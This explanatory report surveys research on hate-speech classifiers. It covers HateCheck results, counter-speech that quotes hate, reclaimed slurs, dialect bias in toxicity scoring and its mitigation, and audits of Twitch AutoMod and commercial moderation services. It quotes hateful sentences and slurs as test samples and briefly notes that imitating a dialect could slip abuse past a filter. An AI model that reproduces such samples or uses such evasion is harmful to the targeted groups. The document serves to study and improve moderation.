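Dixon and colleagues also point out that a biased score doesn't always harm the people it concerns. If a site removes every comment above a threshold, high scores for comments containing "gay" make the subject harder to discuss. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

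### HateCheck

HateCheck is the most widely used set of controlled tests. To design it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flagged people who had quoted a hateful remark to criticise it.

HateCheck has 3,728 short English test cases in 29 categories, 18 of them hateful and 11 harmless. The harmless cases are slight variations on hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each case, and the team discarded any case if fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label.

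The team tested two BERT models, trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, they used the score for attacks on identity, not the toxicity score, and counted text that scored 50% or more as hateful. The table gives the percentage of cases that each model classified correctly, and X stands for a protected group.

| Cases | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
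|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate X" | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| "I love X" | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| "I live with two X" | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| "X lives do not matter" | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| "No X deserves to die" | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hateful slurs | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
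| Quoting hate to denounce it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective was the best at catching hate speech, but it also flagged nearly every harmless sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die". It made few mistakes on ordinary swearing, so rude language in general does not explain its errors. SiftNinja rarely flagged harmless sentences with negation and would have ranked first on a test made up only of harmless sentences, but it caught almost none of the hateful sentences with negation.

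The results for reclaimed slurs depended heavily on the word. The BERT model trained on the Davidson data correctly classified 17 of 19 cases with the N-word ending in "-a" as non-hateful, while the one trained on the Founta data got none right. With "queer", the Davidson model got all 15 cases wrong and the Founta model got 11 right. The models share an architecture, so the difference must come from training. Röttger and colleagues counted the Davidson dataset's "offensive" label as non-hateful, which probably explains that model's good result for the N-word. Both models seem to have learned which words their annotators called hateful rather than how to recognize reclamation.

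HateCheck also includes deliberate misspellings of hateful sentences, which the models generally caught less often than the normal spellings.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 27 categories in most of them. Native speakers wrote the cases, which total 36,582 according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The tests still cover counter-speech but leave out reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases. A model can therefore do well on the tests and still handle reclaimed slurs poorly in the languages that have them. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) later applied the approach to languages of Southeast Asia.

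### Quoting hate speech to oppose it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" is using the words, while someone who writes that the claim "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes is only mentioning them. People often leave out the quotation marks online, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on hateful statements paired with replies written by experts. Perspective's identity-attack score wrongly classed 21% of the replies as hateful, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also missed fewer of the hateful statements than Perspective (20% against 33%), so its lower false positive rate did not come simply from flagging less. The margins of error are wide, about five percentage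 points either way for GPT-4's false positive rate.

GPT-4 was also more likely to flag a reply wrongly when it had mistaken a mention of harmful language for use of it. Across replies to hate speech and to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 16% of those it had mistaken for use and 5% of the others. Prompts explaining the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors.

Perspective did far worse on HateCheck, where it flagged 84% of the replies that quoted hate. Jigsaw may have improved the model in between, but the tests also differ. HateCheck's cases average about nine words, and in this category much of the sentence is the quoted insult. In Gligorić and colleagues' pairs, the longest run of words a reply shared with the original statement averaged only 3.4. A long rebuttal gives a model more evidence of what the writer thinks. Neither percentage is a general error rate for counter-speech.

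*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three language models without training them for the task, and averaged the results over several definitions of hate speech. The table again shows the percentage of harmless cases that each model classified correctly, with Perspective's 2020 results to help show which weaknesses have shrunk. Figures with "over" are for categories outside the 12 on which that model made the most errors.

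| Harmless cases | Perspective, 2020 | Llama-3 | Flan-T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements about a group | 84 | 92 | over 80 | over 76 |
| Positive statements about a group | 54 | 85 | over 80 | over 76 |
| Negated hate | 4 | 63 | 78 | over 76 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28 | 29 | 52 | over 76 |
| Denouncing hate without quoting it | 18 | 20 | 31 | 58 |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | 16 | 6 | 15 | 23 |

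All three models handled negation and positive statements about a group much better than Perspective had. Quoted hate speech remained a serious problem, and Llama-3 did even worse on it than Perspective. Mistral did better with reclaimed slurs, but it also missed 39% of the hateful slurs. Llama-3 missed no more than 8% of any hateful category, which suggests that it flagged most things that looked like hate speech. These models are well behind the best now available, so readers can use the table to see which problems are hard to fix, but not to estimate how often a current model would fail.

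### Slurs and the identity of the speaker

Some groups use insults as a form of friendliness. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", which LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. Perspective rated tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists, according to a summary of the study in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024).

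The comparison did not hold the wording constant. The accounts wrote about different things, and a politely worded racist tweet could correctly get a low toxicity score. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a hate speech classifier would treat the same tweets.

Dorn and colleagues ran a more controlled test. From tweets by people whose Twitter profiles listed non-binary pronouns, they selected apparently friendly uses of slurs that a public classifier had rated highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates and filled each with eight different slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting texts were harmful, with two assessing each text. They considered 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets and 82.4% if the author did not.

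The models mostly scored posts as if every author were outside the group. For authors within the group, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful, compared with about 15.5% if it had flagged every post. The published figures imply that it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless posts. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when they received no information about the author, but 5% or less of the variation in the annotators' judgments.

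Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the models performed worst on 464 posts whose wording made the author's membership of the group clear, such as one that refers to the group as "us". This conclusion is doubtful. Every recall figure for these posts is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of them were harmful, and precision is bound to be low when harmful posts are so rare. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with 80% overall. The other two language models, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, also appear to have had lower false positive rates in the subset. The models apparently did respond to the clues, although 60% is still a very high error rate.

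Telling LLaMA 2 that the author belonged to the group made almost no difference. Adding four worked examples, each with an explanation, raised its precision from 19% to 40% but reduced its recall from 90% to 78%. By the same calculation, its false positive rate fell from about 70% to 21%. To use this prompt, however, a platform would need to know which groups its users belong to, and many users would have good reason not to disclose this.

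The tests also deliberately used difficult posts, based on tweets that a classifier had already rated toxic. Swapping the slurs could make a post less natural, because people do not use "queer" in the same way as the more hostile words on the list.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) reports an audit of four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation, using 300 posts containing the N-word, a slur for gay men or "bitch". Members of the communities concerned labelled the posts. About 59% were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only two of the systems did better, both after receiving definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

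Agreement between the systems and the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the N-word, where no system exceeded 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, so this was not a fair test of a social media filter.

When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, most of Gemma 2's changed verdicts were corrections, while most of Llama 3's were new mistakes. They also added a sentence to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, explaining that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average predicted probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as the model becoming more lenient overall, which risks missing real attacks. That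 risk is real, but the larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the added sentence also helped the model distinguish the two uses a little.

The general-purpose models in the audit included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are several generations old. The newest models may do much better, but the audit gives no reason to assume so. A company also can't fix the problem just by buying a product marketed for moderation.

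### When the community disagrees

A model's low score may also reflect a problem with the labels. The 300 posts came from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 21 annotators from among Black people, LGBTQ people and women. The annotators often disagreed with others in their own community. On a similar scale, where 0 again means chance, their agreement was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.15 for the slur for gay men and 0.06 for the N-word. Because annotators hardly agreed about posts containing the N-word, even an excellent model would struggle to match the majority label from a different small group.

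*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in 4,983 posts, each labelled by five native speakers. Agreement between annotators was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English. They may have disagreed partly because they could see little context. The Italian and Spanish data included users' profile biographies, while the English data had none. The posts and annotators also differed between languages, so the biographies may not fully explain the gap.

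Röttger and colleagues reported annotator agreement of 0.93 on HateCheck, but they had written the cases to be unambiguous. A model that fails one of these cases is clearly wrong, whereas its label for a real tweet with a reclaimed slur may be a reasonable reading of a post that members of the community would also argue about.

This doesn't fully excuse the errors. Chance and colleagues asked the annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for outsiders, except with "bitch". Like the models that Dorn and colleagues tested, Perspective generally scored posts as if outsiders had written them.

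### Accounts of racism

People who describe racist abuse often repeat what the abuser said, so a model that mishandles quotation may flag the victim's post. One of Dorn and colleagues' templates came from a tweet about being called a slur in the street. Their annotators never considered such recollections harmful when the author belonged to the targeted group.

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) studied real posts from a neighbourhood-based social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, as did human users. In a follow-up experiment, merely seeing such a post suppressed had a negative effect on Black American participants.

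Because the posts were real, this is better evidence about everyday moderation than invented sentences would be, but it is less precise about what causes the errors. A model might flag a post because it quotes a slur, mentions race or sounds angry, and each cause would need a different remedy. The finding about human users also matters for platforms that hope to reduce these errors by automating less. Meta's decision to rely more on user reports, for example, could replace models' errors with users' errors. Lee and colleagues found some promise in rewording the guidelines that users see.

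### How often the failures occur

Constructed tests can't show how many posts a platform wrongly removes. On the invented platform with a billion posts, one in 10,000 harmless posts might quote hate speech to denounce it. If the classifier removed 84% of these, Perspective's error rate on such posts in HateCheck, it would wrongly remove about 84,000, nearly as many as the platform's total of 100,000 wrongful removals at its middle threshold. If only one harmless post in a million were of this kind, it would wrongly remove about 840. HateCheck doesn't indicate which figure is closer, because its designers decided how many cases of each kind to include.

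Platforms normally require a higher score for automatic removal, so some of the harmless sentences that Perspective wrongly flagged would stay up or go to a reviewer.

Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result rules out one particular weakness but does not guarantee general ability. A developer could add thousands of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" to the training data, and the model could then pass that category but still flag a news report that quoted a threat. Testing on real comments, rather than sentences written for the test, can reduce this risk. Borkan and colleagues used 450,000 real comments that annotators had labelled for the identities they mention. Those labels show whom a comment is about but not who wrote it, so researchers cannot use them to identify reclaimed slurs.

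## Experiments on reducing dialect bias

Researchers have tried to reduce dialect bias at every stage of building a classifier, from labelling the training posts to setting the threshold. Most published gains are a few percentage points on public Twitter datasets, and some of the methods that achieved them missed many more violations. Much of this work dates from 2020 to 2022, before platforms began moving to LLMs.

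### Relabelling the training posts

People who know a dialect can relabel posts that other annotators may have misread. Sap and colleagues showed that annotators rate AAE tweets as less offensive when they know the dialect, but their experiment did not measure the errors of a model trained on those labels. Relabelling is also slow and expensive, and even annotators from the relevant community may disagree, as they often did in the study by Chance and colleagues.

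Engineers can preserve disagreement between annotators by training on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a growing view that such disagreement is information rather than noise. If three of five annotators call a tweet hateful, its majority-vote label is 1 and its soft label is 0.6. With the soft label, the training error is −0.6 log(score) − 0.4 log(1 − score), which is lowest at a score of 0.6. A platform that automatically removes posts scoring 0.95 or higher would then send similar tweets to a reviewer. Soft labels only help if some annotators recognise the harmless meaning, because a tweet that all five misread still gets a label of 1.

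Software can also do the relabelling. An LLM translates tweets labelled toxic from AAE into standard English, and a tweet gets a new label if a classifier rates its translation harmless. In a 2021 proof of concept that used GPT-3 as the translator, the resulting model showed less dialect and racial bias. The method relies on accurate translation, because if the translator toned down a threat, a real violation would be labelled harmless in the training data.

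### Filtering and reweighting

Filtering removes training posts that a simple model can classify from surface clues, so the final model has to learn from harder ones. It has worked poorly for reducing dialect bias. In 2021, models "debiased" by the methods then available still flagged posts in some dialects disproportionately. Even where those methods narrowed the dialect gap, the models tended to rate tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors.

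Reweighting keeps every post but makes some count for more. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) applies it to two-word phrases that occur mostly in one class. Each tweet gets a weight of 1 + α, and the software calculates, for each phrase and class:

(total weight of tweets with the phrase and that label) / (total weight of all tweets with the phrase)

It then calculates the α values that minimise the largest of these shares across all phrases, with a penalty for large weights. Suppose a phrase occurs in ten tweets, eight of them labelled offensive. With equal weights, the offensive share is 80%. If the two harmless tweets each get a weight of 4, the share falls to 50%, and the phrase no longer predicts either label. During training, the software multiplies each tweet's error by the tweet's weight.

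The team trained BERT on the Davidson data and tested it on 10,000 AAE-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets. Before reweighting, the average probability of "hate speech" was 5.8% for the AAE-aligned tweets and 2.6% for the white-aligned tweets, a ratio of 2.2. Afterwards the figures were 4.3% and 3.1%, a ratio of 1.4. About a quarter of the reduction in the gap came from higher scores for white-aligned tweets, which doesn't help AAE speakers. For "offensive", the ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.8. The test tweets had no labels, so the experiment compared scores and could not measure false positive rates.

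On the Davidson test data, average recall across the three classes fell from 90% to 88% and precision from 91% to 85%. That is a substantial loss in performance, given that the dialect gap narrowed but did not close.

### Penalising a model for encoding dialect

Adversarial training is meant to stop a classifier from using dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained three networks. An encoder turns a tweet into a vector, a classifier predicts the tweet's toxicity label from that vector, and an adversary is trained to predict from the same vector whether the tweet is in African American English.

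The team first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. They then alternated between two steps. In one, the adversary learned to detect the dialect. In the other, the encoder and classifier changed to minimise this quantity, averaged over all tweets:

α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

L measures the error of a prediction. The first term is the usual classification error, which is small when the model reproduces the annotators' label. The second is smallest when the adversary puts the chance that the tweet is in AAE at 50%, which means it can only guess. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and the team settled on 0.05.

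That choice gives a lot of weight to hiding the dialect. If the adversary is 90% sure that a tweet is in AAE, its error against the target of 0.5 is 1.20, compared with 0.69 if it is guessing. Reducing the adversary from 90% sure to guessing lowers the total by about 0.49. If the classifier went from a confident correct answer to a confident wrong one on the same tweet, its error would rise from 0.12 to 2.2, but the total would rise by only 0.10.

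The table shows the false positive rate on AAE tweets with and without the adversary. The second test in each pair used about 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, all of which the team assumed to be harmless.

| Training data | AAE tweets tested | Label | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta test set | Abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Founta test set | Hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% |
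| Founta | Blodgett collection | Abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Founta | Blodgett collection | Hateful | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Davidson test set | Offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Davidson test set | Hate speech | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Davidson | Blodgett collection | Offensive | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Davidson | Blodgett collection | Hate speech | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each dataset, while F1 rose slightly. Xia and colleagues did not publish false positive rates for other tweets, so the change in the gap between dialects is unknown.

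They attribute the failure on the Davidson data to the test set, in which annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 49 on which the method could improve. The test set can't be the whole explanation, because the results also got worse on the much larger Blodgett sample. The training data probably contributed too. If nearly every AAE tweet is labelled toxic, a model can hardly discard signs of dialect without also discarding signs of toxicity. Even on the Founta data, the adversary could detect some dialect, and trying to remove more of it made the classifier much less accurate.

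*Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) trains a model to recognise dialect as a side task, on the theory that this will help it distinguish dialect from bias.

### A second classifier or a second threshold

In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), Halevy, Harris and colleagues used a second BERT classifier to recheck some of the tweets flagged by a general one. They pretrained the second model on unlabelled tweets in AAE and fine-tuned it on the labelled ones. It made the final decision on any flagged tweet that Blodgett and colleagues' estimator gave at least a 60% chance of being in AAE, so it could remove flags but not add them.

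On the Founta data, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3% and F1 stayed the same. But the test set contained only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *Your fairness may vary* that gaps between groups can vary even more than accuracy when the same model starts training from different random values. This is another reason to be cautious about such small gains.

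Halevy, Harris and colleagues also combined several datasets, once with a broad toxicity label and once with hate speech alone.

| Measure | Toxicity, general model | Toxicity, with second model | Hate speech, general model | Hate speech, with second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, AAE | 30.0% | 27.7% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| False positive rate, standard English | 4.6% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
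| Missed violations, AAE | 0.8% | 1.6% | 52.4% | 79.5% |
| F1, all tweets | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.522 | 0.516 |

For hate speech, the system reversed the gap in false positives but missed four-fifths of the AAE tweets labelled hateful. AAE tweets are such a small part of the data that F1 barely changed, so a company that checked only its overall score would not have noticed the problem.

A simpler option is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier bell-curve example, this equalised false positive rates but lost some recall in the dialect. Baldini and colleagues tested a more elaborate version that transforms a finished model's scores, which avoids the expense of retraining. They measured bias as the larger of the gaps between groups in recall and in false positive rate. In one case the method halved this gap and reduced accuracy by only 2%. However, the groups were posts that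 mentioned religion and posts that did not, which is easier for software to determine than a writer's dialect. Another method they tried changes some decisions at random to equalise the rates, so two people could post the same sentence and get different results.

Some philosophers object to the goal itself. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates, because achieving them can require different thresholds for different groups regardless of the groups' interests. This is a good argument against equalising the rates for their own sake, and the incompatibility theorems described earlier also limit what a platform can equalise. The argument is weaker against correcting scores that mean different things in different dialects, because applying a single threshold to those scores already treats the groups unequally.

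### What Google and Twitter tried

Google researchers Prost and Beutel (2020) explain in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* why the company looked for an alternative to group thresholds. Privacy policies often rule out such thresholds, and many users never state their demographics or later delete that information. Google had also tried adversarial training but found that it made models break down too often.

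MinDiff instead adds a penalty to the training error when scores for harmless posts depend on the writer's group. The first version pushed the average and spread of scores to be equal across groups, and a later one compares the whole distributions. MinDiff needs group information for only a small sample of training posts. Prost and Beutel report that Google launched improvements in several classifiers that moderate content quality, but they do not name the classifiers or give results for any dialect.

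When Halevy, Harris and colleagues applied MinDiff to AAE in the Founta data, average F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.43 and varied widely between runs. The false positive rate for AAE dropped to 8%, but the model missed about half of the toxic AAE tweets, so it probably flagged very few tweets of any kind in some runs. Google may have had better data and more time to adjust the method.

*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022), published by Twitter, examined a live model that kept "marginally abusive" English tweets out of recommendations to people who didn't follow the writer. The model did not remove tweets. Twitter chose some of the training examples from tweets that the current model scored highly, so abusive uses of a word were over-represented and the model's mistakes could reinforce themselves.

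The team identified the words most associated with false positives, including identity terms, reclaimed slurs and "ass" used as a grammatical word. They then added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing such words to the 515,000 already in the training data. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst word from 0.317 to 0.264 on the measure that Borkan and colleagues proposed for detecting false positives. Results improved for some words and got worse for others, and the team could not explain why. Overall performance fell slightly, but within the margin of error.

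Yee and colleagues describe the improvements as minimal and do not say that Twitter deployed the new model. Facebook also reweighted hate speech in 2020, but by the severity of the attack rather than the writer's dialect.

### Telling an LLM about the dialect or speaker

An operator using an LLM can try to reduce dialect bias by adding a sentence to the instructions, but the results so far are discouraging. Naming the dialect backfired in Okpala and Cheng's experiment, and naming the author's group barely helped LLaMA 2 in tests by Dorn and colleagues. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) suggests why mentioning a dialect can do harm. It found that describing someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model text in the dialect, though it tested associations and decisions about people, not hate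 speech.

Chance and Chang gave definitions of reclaimed speech to the six systems that accept such instructions. F1 for recognising reclaimed slurs rose in four and fell in two. ShieldGemma gained the most, rising from 0.45 to 0.64, but labelling every post as reclaimed would have scored about 0.74. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed speech appeared even in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

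Another approach asks the LLM to judge a post as a member of the group it concerns. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,200 machine-generated statements about six groups. Averaged across the groups, the published rates are:

| Instruction | False positive rate | Missed hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 6.7% | 50% |
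| One-line persona from the group | 4.3% | 59% |
| Detailed persona from the group | 8.4% | 42% |

Gajewska and colleagues conclude that personas can help to address bias, but the averages suggest that the personas mainly made the model more lenient or more strict, which a platform could achieve by moving a threshold. The statements tested were also not in dialect. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* that LLMs used only some of the demographic details in a persona and tended towards an aggregate view, so simulated annotators are a doubtful substitute for people who speak the dialect.

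### Objections to using dialect or race

Platforms usually don't know which dialect a user speaks, and guessing is risky. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that a dialect detector can act as a proxy for race. Yee and colleagues add that users may not want a company to infer such things about them, and that the data could be misused or encourage stereotypes. EU data protection law also restricts the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, which a stored dialect score might do.

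These objections apply most strongly to group thresholds and specialised classifiers, which need a guess about the dialect or group behind every post they might treat differently. Adversarial training and MinDiff use that information only while training the model, so a company could collect it from volunteers and the finished filter would not need to classify anyone. Twitter's keyword method used no demographic data at all. Yee and colleagues hoped it would also help with AAE, citing evidence that swearing and word choice cause more of the bias than grammar does. That may not hold for LLMs, since Törnberg found that grammatical changes alone made most of them more likely to label a message toxic.

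Leniency towards a dialect can also expose its speakers to more abuse. When Halevy, Harris and colleagues reviewed the 17 AAE errors from one run, they found two tweets attacking Black people that the general classifier had caught and the specialised one had let through. One told Haitians to kill themselves, and the other mockingly imitated Black speech. The estimator had mistaken both for AAE. Requiring 80% confidence instead of 60% would have prevented both mistakes, but people could still imitate a dialect to get past the filter. Gajewska and colleagues raise a similar concern about personas.

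The team replies that many apparent misses were not hate speech. The review included ten tweets that annotators had labelled toxic and the system had passed, and the team judged five harmless, two unclear and three toxic. This is a fair point about the labels, although the researchers were judging their own system. The number of errors also matches the broad toxicity data, where few violations were missed, so the review does not justify the much larger rise in missed hate speech. To settle the question, a platform would need to have speakers of the dialect relabel the test posts and to measure separately how many attacks on those speakers the new filter misses.

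## Outside audits of live filters and random samples of posts

Outsiders rarely see the posts that a large platform removes, and if software blocks a post on upload, only the writer and the company know that it existed. Researchers usually can't run their own sentences through a platform's filter without showing hate speech to other users. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, searched the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts for a closed test space and advanced moderation tools, and found two candidates, Reddit and Twitch. Most outside studies have had to test something other than the filter that removes posts on a major network.

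### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live-video site where viewers type messages in a chat beside the stream. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to detect suspicious messages and holds them until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Each streamer chooses which kinds of message AutoMod looks for in their own channel and sets its strictness from 0 to 4.

Shukla and colleagues opened Twitch streams that nobody else was watching and ran three bots in each test. One bot sent messages, another recorded the ones that appeared in chat, and the third received AutoMod's notices of held messages. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent about 300,000 messages from four public datasets. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team needed at least 30 accounts. The table gives the results with every hate speech filter at its strictest setting.

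| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Sentences written to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets | 94% | 3% |
| All four | | 78% | 16% |

About 90% of the missed messages contained no swearing. When the team replaced the names of groups in 110 missed messages with slurs for those groups, AutoMod blocked all 110.

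The team scored AutoMod against the datasets' labels rather than Twitch's rules. For the Social Bias Inference Corpus, they counted a post as hateful if all its annotators had called it offensive. Offensive is a broader category, so some of the apparent misses there may be rude posts that a hate speech filter should leave alone. The gap is too large for this to explain most of it, especially since the slur test clearly shows what AutoMod responds to.

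Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense or as terms of endearment when the intent is clear. To test this, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless statements, such as educational ones, that used them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. This is strong evidence that the filter makes little use of context within a message. These rates are not general false positive rates, because every statement contained a phrase likely to set the filter off. On the ordinary social media posts in the table, AutoMod blocked 9% of the harmless ones.

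The team also concluded that AutoMod ignores the rest of the conversation. They sent 100 hateful messages alone, then mixed them with 100 harmless ones, and AutoMod blocked the same 35 both times. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so they gave no grounds for different decisions, even by a filter that took the conversation into account.

Some messages never reached AutoMod, apparently because a site-wide list of banned words stopped them first. Both forms of the N-word were common in these messages. The audit did not measure dialect, but if the list works as the team suspects, it would stop AAE speakers from using the friendly form with friends, whatever the streamer's settings. The list also protects groups unevenly. With the filter for race and religion off, it accounted for 37% of the anti-Black messages that Twitch stopped, but 6% of the anti-Jewish and 9% of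 the anti-Muslim ones.

### Moderation services for smaller sites

Many websites send their users' comments to a technology company for scoring, as publishers have done with Perspective. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service flagged and the share of hateful texts that it missed, on three of the study's four datasets.

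| Service | Civil Comments: flagged | Civil Comments: missed | HateXplain: flagged | HateXplain: missed | Social Bias: flagged | Social Bias: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
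| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective's error rate on harmless texts ranged from 3% to 42%, depending on the dataset. Its best result was on Civil Comments, which Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, published. HateXplain consists of short texts in which even neutral names for minorities usually appear in hateful sentences, so its harmless examples are unusually hard to classify.

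Google's service flagged more harmless text than the other services did. It flagged 385 of 400 machine-written statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. Google warns customers in its documentation not to rely on the scores for accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services ranked texts better than they classified them, which suggests that badly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors.

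To find out what triggered high scores, the team swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the corresponding majority term, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Two members of the team also read a sample of 928 false positives. Depending on the service, they attributed 1% to 7% of the false positives to dialect and 6% to 9% to speech that opposed hate. Nobody labelled the dialect of the harmless texts that the services handled correctly, so the study can't show whether speakers of AAE faced a higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

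The readers also doubted some of the labels. They thought 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, and they were unsure about another 11%.

### The same sentence in seven systems

One moderation system may flag a post that another allows. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences. The systems included Perspective, OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and general-purpose LLMs such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software generated the sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]". The sentences covered 125 groups, and some included a call to harm the group named.

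The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service, but this comparison means little by itself because the systems use different scales. Mistral's service seemed to flag sentences scoring above about 0.63, and OpenAI's those above about 0.40. Comparing groups within a system is more informative. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average of 0.81 but the same sentences about "woke people" only 0.42, while Mistral's gave them 0.97 and 0.94. The choice of supplier therefore affects which groups a site protects, although many platforms don't count political opinion as a protected characteristic and would want the two groups treated differently.

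The systems also scored praise differently. For positive sentences without slurs, most averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.03. When a positive sentence contained a slur for Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, and OpenAI's from 0.02 to 0.14.

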